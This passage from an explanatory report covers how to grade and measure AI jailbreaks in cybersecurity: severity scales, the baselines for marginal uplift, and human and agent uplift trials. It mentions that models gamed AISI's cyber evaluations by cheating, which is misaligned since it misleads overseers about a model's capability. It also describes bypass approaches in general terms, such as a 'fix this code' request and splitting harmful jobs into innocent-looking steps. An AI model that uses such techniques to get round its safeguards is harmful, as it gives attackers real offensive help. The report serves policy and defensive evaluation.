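The department may then lift the control or approve a licence. The president can keep the control anyway on national-security grounds, but the government is then supposed to negotiate with the supplying country to cut off the other source. Trying to close both sources is a sensible answer to overdetermination, where closing only one achieves nothing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also recognises, as general policy, that unilateral US controls tend to be less effective when a product is widely available abroad.

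Anthropic may not have been able to use this procedure in June 2026. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on a rule about military-intelligence users and a law on emerging technology, which the procedure may not cover. The controls also lasted only 18 days, probably too short for a formal assessment. But the criteria show what a stricter version of Anthropic's argument would have required.

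Most of Anthropic's evidence would not have counted, because only one of the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, came from a foreign company. Comparable quality would have been even harder to prove, because the order restricted two whole models and Kimi had matched Fable 5 only on the tasks Anthropic retested. That match would have been good evidence that the bypass added little on those tasks, but weak evidence that a foreign buyer could find a substitute for Fable 5, and even weaker evidence for Mythos 5.

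The requirement for sufficient quantity would need some adaptation for AI models. With machine tools, officials can ask how many a foreign factory can produce. Anyone can copy a downloadable model without limit, but a company hosting a model needs enough computing power to serve new customers, and it can refuse them.

The rule that the source must be foreign suggests a better baseline for judging a bypass. Washington can restrict American products itself, so their availability doesn't mean that a control must fail. Under the same principle, two American AI companies could not each excuse a bypass by citing the other's. A regulator would ask what attackers could still get after it had closed every source it could.

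## Scoring how serious a bypass is

In early July 2026, just after Claude Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades cybersecurity bypasses from 0 to 4. Anthropic hoped the scale would let developers and governments discuss a bypass in the same terms, which they had failed to do in June. The scale is mostly a marginal-uplift test, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, however easy it is to use.

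### The four axes

Anthropic scores each bypass on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the bypass could cause real trouble. The table combines the July draft with Anthropic's shorter outline of 30 June, which appears in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

| Axis | Low score | High score |
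|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
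| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

A bypass can score high on capability gain, which concerns skill in hacking, but low on ease of weaponization, which concerns skill in using AI. For example, an expert in prompting might need days to get a bypass working, and then obtain an attack that few hackers could write.

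Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert's judgement to pick out the two.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains that a technique also counts as a gain if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task that attackers could have done without it. For example, an attacker who could write a program alone in a month gains something if the model writes it in an hour.

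### From four scores to one level

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times as serious, a CJS-4 bypass would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 bypass, and an error of one level would misjudge a bypass's seriousness by a factor of four.

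Mitchell gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A bypass that produces a textbook SQL injection, which makes a website's database run an attacker's commands, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach the technique.

The second example shows why the scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. An attacker who uses the SQL bypass is no better off than one who reads the tutorial, so R1 equals R0. Yet the bypass might work on the first try and be known to everyone, and addition alone could then give it a fairly high score.

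In all other cases, the provisional level is a floor, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- The bypass has produced something grave in its own right, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to repair the safeguard soon.
- The bypass is materially more dangerous in combination with others that are still open.

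The floor stops a company from calculating an inconvenient result and then arguing for a lower one, but the company could still choose lower scores for the axes before the calculation.

It is unclear whether an assessor may raise a bypass's score after scoring has stopped at zero. Suppose one bypass gets a model to plan attacks and another gets it to run hacking tools, and attackers can find each kind of help elsewhere. Together, the two bypasses might produce an automated attacker that isn't available elsewhere, but an assessor who scored them separately would give each a zero.

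### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep records of their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Anthropic gives three versions of an example in which someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw, and the bypass counts as severe. The third is set today, when the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in each version, but in the third the capability gain is zero, so the bypass is rated CJS-0.

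The lower score makes sense here because the publicity that made the model's help useless to attackers also gave defenders scanners and a fix. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly observes that an advanced capability today may later become common defensive practice.

But a baseline can also change without making anyone safer. If a careless company had released a second model in December 2021 that could find Log4Shell, the capability gain from bypassing the first model would have fallen to zero, even though nobody had repaired any servers. A CJS score is therefore hard to interpret unless the assessor records its date and what attackers could already use.

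### What Fable 5 is supposed to block

Alongside the scale, Anthropic published a list of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block. It sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
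| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Repairing known flaws, debugging, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The rules for prohibited uses are an output test, one form of the absolute standard. Anthropic prohibits these uses because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders, or could do very serious harm. It acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some of them, such as evading security software, but still prohibits them. It makes no exception for help that is available elsewhere, either for these uses or for writing exploits, which it puts in the second category.

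A search for vulnerabilities, however, moves from the high-risk to the low-risk category once other widely available models can find the same flaws. Anthropic argues that letting Fable 5 find and fix them too is then beneficial. This is the marginal-uplift standard with a post-AI baseline.

That rule will be hard to apply with a classifier, because a request to review code looks the same whether the code contains an obvious mistake or one that only top experts could spot. Nobody knows which it is until the review is over. This uncertainty is a good reason for a safety margin.

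*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes basing refusals on the content of requests. It argues that this would remove inconsistencies in current models' behaviour and let each organisation tune its own policy to the risk. An organisation using this approach would still have to decide whether help available elsewhere counts as a risk.

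Because Anthropic's rules and its scale use different standards, a bypass can violate a strict prohibition and still score zero. If someone got Fable 5 to write ransomware no better than what criminals can already download, the model would have done something Anthropic never allows, but the result would be CJS-0. The two judgements are compatible because the rule covers what the model should refuse, while the score indicates how urgently people should respond. But an official who saw only the score might think the safeguard had worked. Reporting the score together with the category the bypass reached would prevent this.

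### A proposal for government grading

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that the US government do the grading. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) also has four axes:

- Universality is whether the bypass works for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent.
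- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from mild or already available help to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass, from one sophisticated team to anybody who can copy a published prompt.

Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, except that universality extends beyond cybersecurity. Depth has no direct counterpart on the CJS scale, but it is a useful addition because a model that can work through a long attack by itself is more dangerous than one that answers a single question. Hayum reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a bypass of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, then took days to extend it to longer agentic work. An assessor using the CNAS axes would have graded the later version as more serious.

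The unlocks axis has no obvious grade for publicly downloadable instructions for a devastating attack. Its lowest grade covers both mild help and help that is already available, while its highest requires the help to be both dangerous and new. This is a weakness because the absolute and marginal standards disagree on such cases.

CNAS would give the work to the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. They would receive reports of bypasses, reproduce each one and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then assess its severity, share what they learned within the government, and decide how to disclose it safely. Depending on the result, the government could ask for a repair to one safeguard or a broader redesign, restrict access to users with verified identities, or cut off public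 access. It could also help likely victims strengthen their defences.

The two agencies would also meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders of safeguards were ahead, which can change quickly. Hayum notes that by January 2026, 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal bypass of Anthropic's defences. In April, the UK institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The tests involved different companies' systems, so they are only loosely comparable.

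### How security teams grade software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by the non-profit FIRST and grades software flaws from 0 to 10. The current version, set out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, separates a flaw's inherent severity from the danger it currently poses.

The Base metrics describe the flaw itself, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network. Threat metrics reflect current intelligence about attacks, and Environmental metrics reflect a particular organisation's systems. A Supplemental group adds background without changing the score. The security company Rapid7 (2023) notes that software vendors and researchers provide the Base metrics, while organisations that use the software must provide the Threat and Environmental metrics.

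If an organisation leaves those out, the formula uses their worst-case values. A flaw therefore starts with its highest score, which drops only when someone has a reason to lower it. A scanner that detects the flaw has no effect on its Base score.

The CJS scale has no such split. Capability gain combines the danger of the help with what attackers already have, so the score for the Log4Shell bypass falls to zero, and the scale does not separately record that the model can find a flaw of that kind. An assessor who followed CVSS more closely would give two grades, one for everything the bypass makes possible and one for what it adds today. The second would equal the first until the developer proved that attackers had another source. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, which usually has the best access to its model and test results.

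The history of CVSS suggests that people might ignore one of the two grades. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* reports that most organisations look only at the Base score, which Christopher Turner, an adviser at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls "simply incorrect". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding the other metrics. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. With bypasses, officials and reporters could make the same mistake by quoting only the more alarming grade.

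Resilient Cyber also criticises the CJS axes for leaving out how an organisation uses the model. The same bypass is far more serious in an agent with free access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Organisations would have to adjust the scores for this themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects most won't, judging by their record with CVSS.

### Who chooses the baseline

The severity score for Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 depends heavily on capability gain. Asking the model to "fix this code" takes little skill, and anyone could try it once the press had published the phrase. The bypass would therefore have scored high on discoverability and probably on ease of weaponization. But if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same work, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. Someone who believed, as David Sacks did, that it gave access to Mythos's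 unrestricted cyber abilities would have given it the highest capability score and a total near the top of the scale.

Using the scale, the two sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about capability gain. Settling who was right would still have required a test on flaws that weaker models cannot find.

An assessor has a lot of freedom in measuring that gain, starting with which tools to include in the baseline. In its June outline, Anthropic explicitly included weaker AI models. Its July description was vaguer, listing scanners, other security tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". The Log4Shell example clearly includes other models, though. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had already called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that the industry might benefit from a common practice.

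The assessor also has to decide how many attempts and how much help to give the other models. A model that finds a certain flaw in only 1% of attempts has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in 200. A company that stopped at the first success could report that the weaker model "can find" the flaw, although an attacker would have to pay for all those attempts and check the results. Telling the weaker model which file to look at would distort the comparison further. A published score would be more convincing if the company included the prompts, the number of attempts and any hints.

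A developer has an interest in low scores for its own product, since a high one might lead to bad publicity or another government order. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers already contest the severity of findings from FAR.AI, a non-profit he leads that tests many companies' models before release. They listen to its reports, he says, but set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

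The CNAS proposal would reduce this conflict of interest because government testers would run the comparison themselves. It could also help when two companies each excuse a bypass by pointing to the other's model. An agency that received both reports could ask what would happen if both companies fixed their bypasses, a question neither has much reason to ask on its own.

### Whether to add the scores

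Adding the scores can make sense because the damage from a bypass depends roughly on how much it helps each attacker multiplied by how many attacks it helps with. If each point on an axis multiplies the danger by k, scores of a and b multiply it by kᵃ × kᵇ, which is kᵃ⁺ᵇ. Adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the two effects, which fits Anthropic's intention that each level be several times more serious than the last.

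A capability gain of zero should cancel the danger from the other axes, but k⁰ is 1, so the calculation leaves that danger unchanged. The rule that stops the scoring corrects this.

0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models, has a rival scoring system without such a rule. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* grades bypasses from 0 to 10 with a weighted sum: 25% for the share of developers affected, 15% for the share of models, 30% for flexibility across subjects and 30% for the danger of the output. By the formula alone, a technique that worked on every model and every subject would score 7 even if its output were harmless.

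0DIN lists no factor for what attackers already have, and its score rises as a technique affects more companies. On the CJS scale, affecting more companies could lower the score. If a technique works on every company's model, each company might say that attackers can get the same help from the others, and report a capability gain of zero. To prevent this, an assessor would have to exclude from the baseline any help that attackers can get only by using the same bypass on another model.

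Anthropic's method also gives a point the same weight on every axis. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4 and an assessor compares two bypasses.

| Bypass | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular trick that helps novices a little | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Secret technique that finds one unknown flaw in software on millions of servers | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

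The popular trick gets the higher total, though most governments would surely worry more about the secret technique. Anthropic anticipates this problem. Its first reason for raising a level is a critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable. But the assessor can choose not to raise the level, which leaves the most dangerous kind of narrow bypass to the judgement of someone who may work for the developer.

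A fixed rule would be safer. For example, any bypass that revealed an unrepaired flaw with a CVSS Base score of 9 or more could start at CJS-3. To stay consistent with the marginal standard, the rule would need an exception for flaws that ordinary tools also find.

The zero for breadth is also easy to misapply. Using a technique once shows that it works on at least one vulnerability, not that it works on only one. A bypass used to find Log4Shell in 2021 might well have helped find flaws in other programs, and it would have stayed open after Log4j was repaired. The assessor should therefore try the technique on other software before giving it a zero.

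### Later versions and other scales

Judging by Ferreira's description, the rating system the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November has criteria much like Anthropic's first three axes. Measuring added capability has thus moved from one company's draft to an industry body's proposal.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organisation to own the standard, because a scale run by the companies it grades will have trouble winning trust. Its first choice is OWASP, a non-profit known for listing common software weaknesses. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers problems such as tampering with training data and was at version 0.8 when the article appeared. The article's author is a founding member of that project, along with representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies.

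*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework uses a baseline, or which one.

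## Measuring uplift with human trials and AI agents

An uplift trial gives an AI model to some people and not to others to estimate what the model adds. In late 2025, the American research organisation RAND ran one in which people tried to break into test systems. Those with AI did somewhat better on the easiest challenge, but the differences were generally small enough to be due to chance. By April 2026, AI agents, which run programs and work through many steps on their own, could finish all of the trial's challenges with almost no human help.

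### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a control group without it, and both groups attempt the same tasks. If risk means the chance that an attacker succeeds, the AI group's success rate estimates R1, the control group's estimates R0, and the difference is the uplift.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. But the agents weren't assigned at random, so the pattern may partly reflect which teams chose to use them.

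Participants can't legally attack a real company, so cyber trials use capture-the-flag challenges. Each participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves hidden text as proof. Researchers often sort participants into skill tiers, because a model that helps beginners a lot may add little for professionals.

Trial participants are rarely much like criminals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most hands-on laboratory trials will recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and know something about AI. They may still give up sooner than someone who expects a ransom. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do.

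The researchers also choose what to measure. Completion of a whole attack is the measure closest to real harm, but someone who fails at the last step scores the same as someone who never started. Counting steps or hours captures more, though it is less clear how much danger an extra step represents.

The control group's tools determine the baseline. Most trials allow the internet but no AI, so the baseline is pre-AI. The ban on AI is getting harder to enforce, since search engines now include AI answers and participants can use a chatbot at home. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift is 15 percentage points instead of 20.

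A trial of a bypass under a post-AI baseline would need a control group that uses the best models attackers can already get. None of the human trials described here had one.

### RAND's trial of 157 people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND's trial to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom worked with AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

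Participants faced three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete break-in. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 points | 5 points |
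| Speed of those who finished a challenge, relative to the control group | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The estimates for completing a chain and the gains in speed were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced differences as large. The speed gains are also harder to interpret because they are based only on people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, their times would make the AI group look slower than it should.

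Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI helped novices more by giving them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, than by improving their work throughout. If that is right, the main danger from these models may have been that more people would attempt attacks, which a trial with a fixed number of participants can't measure.

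The models' safeguards were also active. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift that ordinary users got from models with safeguards on. People with a reliable way to bypass the safeguards might have done better.

### What a null result can rule out

A null result is one in which researchers find no statistically significant effect. How reassuring it is depends on the trial's power, the chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest increase that a trial can detect with that power is roughly:

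Increase ≈ 2.8 × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]

Here p₀ is the success rate without AI, p₁ is the rate with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84, for 80% power.

RAND's trial had about 78 people per group. If 20% of a control group that size succeeded, the AI group would need a true success rate of about 40%, double the control group's, before the trial could be expected to detect the model's effect. Putting those rates into the formula gives a detectable difference of 2.8 × √(0.40 / 78), or about 20 percentage points.

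| True increase from 20% | Chance of detecting it with 78 per group | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% | 1,090 |
| 10 points | 31% | 290 |
| 15 points | 57% | 135 |
| 20 points | 80% | 78 |

Dividing participants into skill tiers makes real effects even harder to detect. If half of each group were novices, the smallest detectable increase among novices would be about 29 points. An observed increase of 18 points could then easily fail to reach significance, even if it were real.

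This makes the marginal-uplift standard hard to apply, because it needs evidence that the increase is below some tolerance T. If T were 2 points, a trial would need more than 6,500 people per group to detect an increase of that size. With groups of 78, even if both succeeded exactly 20% of the time, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 13. A developer that followed the Berkeley researchers' advice, and required the upper end of the interval to be below T, could not pass the model on that evidence.

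A small trial can also overstate an effect. With 78 people per group, an observed increase must be about 13 points to be statistically significant, so if the true increase were 5 points, any significant increase would be more than double the true one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the problems of low statistical power. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally recommends that developers state which effects their trials have enough power to detect.

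RAND's result on the harder chains is more informative, because almost nobody with AI finished them. If none of 78 people had succeeded, the true success rate would probably be below 4%. Any uplift must then have been small too, whatever the control group's success rate. For these chains, it is reasonable to conclude that the chatbots of 2025 could not enable most non-experts to complete a whole attack in a day.

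### Partial progress in cyber and biology trials

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller cyber trial by Che, Poveda and colleagues, got a clearer result by counting steps. In the trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, using either AI-written code or only the internet. Those with the code got about 0.9 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

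Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits RAND's tentative evidence that novices benefit more, although a separate analysis of the effect on each task found no statistically significant result. Che and colleagues also found that models rarely refused when a harmful job was divided into innocent-looking steps, even though the same models recognised the danger in a separate test.

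In the best-documented trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The 77 people in the AI group could use leading models with their safety classifiers off. The 76 in the control group had ordinary internet access, with AI models blocked on their devices and on the network. Four people in the control group reported occasionally using AI to help with the study, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

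Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. In percentage points, which the marginal standard uses, the upper end is an increase of only about 6 points, because so few people succeeded. An increase of that size might be tolerable for website vandalism, but not for a step towards a pandemic.

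The AI group did better on some intermediate measures. In cell culture (keeping cells alive outside the body), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with AI than without.

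The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that AI probably helped, but not by a large factor.

The conversations suggest why good test scores didn't lead to more success. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the course of the study, participants without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it came to think it was helping less.

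Results can be much more worrying when a trial measures a different outcome. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with using only the internet. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because writing a sound plan and carrying it out are different skills. But a headline such as "five times more likely" or "no uplift" is of little use unless it names the task.

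### Anthropic's trial of a bypass

Anthropic tested the uplift from a bypass directly in 2025. The models are now old, but the design is still useful. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes 24 novices with science or engineering backgrounds who had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Anthropic divided them equally into three groups:

- a control group with internet search only
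- a group with an unguarded model
- a group with a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's bypass whenever the model refused.

The difference between the unguarded group and the control group is the most uplift the model could give, and the difference between the bypass group and the control group is the uplift from this particular bypass. A developer needs both figures because a model can be dangerous without safeguards even when a particular bypass is not.

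Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which performed about the same. Participants had used the bypass to get answers about virology, so the guarded model would have failed a test of its outputs. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had seriously degraded the model's abilities, but cautioned that other bypasses might not do the same.

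With eight people per group, a trial can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.5 standard deviations, so Anthropic may have missed a moderate benefit from the bypass. The bypass group also had an extra day because of technical problems. The extra day should have helped the group, unless it had already lost more than a day of work to those problems.

The same report has other evidence that bypasses can degrade answers. In a public challenge about chemical weapons, Anthropic scored answers by whether they contained the details that an unguarded model frequently gave. Successful bypasses averaged 4.8 points per question, compared with 7.0 for the unguarded model. But the challengers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had little reason to seek a better one. AISI's later universal bypasses barely reduced accuracy, so developers can't assume that every bypass will be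 as unhelpful as the one Anthropic tested.

The experiment Mowshowitz proposed for Fable 5 has a different control group, people using weaker public models, because the dispute was about what Amazon's technique added beyond what those models already offered.

### RAND's follow-up with AI agents

On 25 June 2026, four weeks after publishing the human trial, RAND reported results for AI agents on the same challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The agents used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models through Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. They solved each challenge in under an hour, and all the challenges together cost less than $20.

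The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program hung. In the human trial, almost everyone had failed the harder challenges, even technical participants with AI and eight hours to work. Now anyone who can install Claude Code could apparently complete them. Installing it can still put off a beginner, but a chatbot can help with that.

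After the human trial, a developer could have argued that AI gave non-experts little help with complete attacks. By June, a developer could no longer safely claim this about models already on public sale. RAND now considered it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

The follow-up had no control group of its own, but the control group from the human trial gives an approximate R0. R0 was close to zero on the harder challenges, while an agent that solves them puts R1 close to 100%. Even a trial with low sensitivity could detect an effect that large. However, the comparison is less clean than a randomised one because the models were newer and could also act for themselves instead of advising a person. RAND's summary does not separate the effects of these two changes.

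The agents also had advantages that a real attacker might not. Nobody was defending the systems, and in one case a model built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a warning about real systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. The earlier progress also made that run faster and cheaper than it would have been on a fresh system.

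The follow-up matters for judging a bypass mainly because it raised the post-AI baseline. Opus 4.6 was publicly available, so bypassing a stronger model's safeguards would add little to what attackers already had on challenges like RAND's. A comparison with people using only the internet would still show a huge uplift. Researchers would have needed harder targets to measure what Fable 5 added.

### AISI's cyber time horizons and hardest range

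AISI tracks how quickly agents are improving by estimating their cyber time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses a reliability of 80% and estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

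The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit.

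Other evidence also points to fast growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a firm that tested ten security professionals, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's own estimate from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out.

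AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range in every run they completed. That range had stronger security controls than the older network and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

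Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Time horizons measure what a model can do without comparing it to what attackers could do otherwise, so they are closer to the absolute standard. The Zero Energy result can also serve as a marginal comparison, because AISI tried an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same network. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the gap between Sol and the two Astra models indicates how much more an attacker could do by completely bypassing an Astra model's safeguards than by completely bypassing Sol's. On this network, Sol never succeeded, while the Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

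Such scores can be too high or too low. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make a model look more capable than it is. Limits on computing can make a model look less capable. AISI let agents use up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thought they would probably do even better with more.

### What 832 banned accounts show

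Field evidence covers people who really intended to attack someone. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's activity to a public catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

Most users wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). The lateral movement group averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. These figures are compatible with RAND's finding that novices gained most at the start of an attack, though the two studies define stages differently.

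The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work more easily. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score also combines the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible impact, so it could rise because Anthropic caught more determined criminals, even if each got no more help than before.

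The study has no control group, so it can't show what these people would have achieved without Claude. Its sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyse, which leaves out anyone who evaded detection or used another company's model. The study is good evidence that criminals use AI throughout their attacks, but weak evidence of how much AI helps them.

It does help show who the trials leave out. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The highest-scoring user ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. That person or group connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools and let it scan networks, steal passwords and move between systems largely by itself. The campaign broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

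While participants in RAND's trial were asking chatbots for advice and mostly failing, a capable attacker was already using an AI agent to break into real networks. This doesn't contradict the trial, which tested what non-experts could do with a chatbot in a day. But a government that had relied on the trial alone would have missed the more serious danger.

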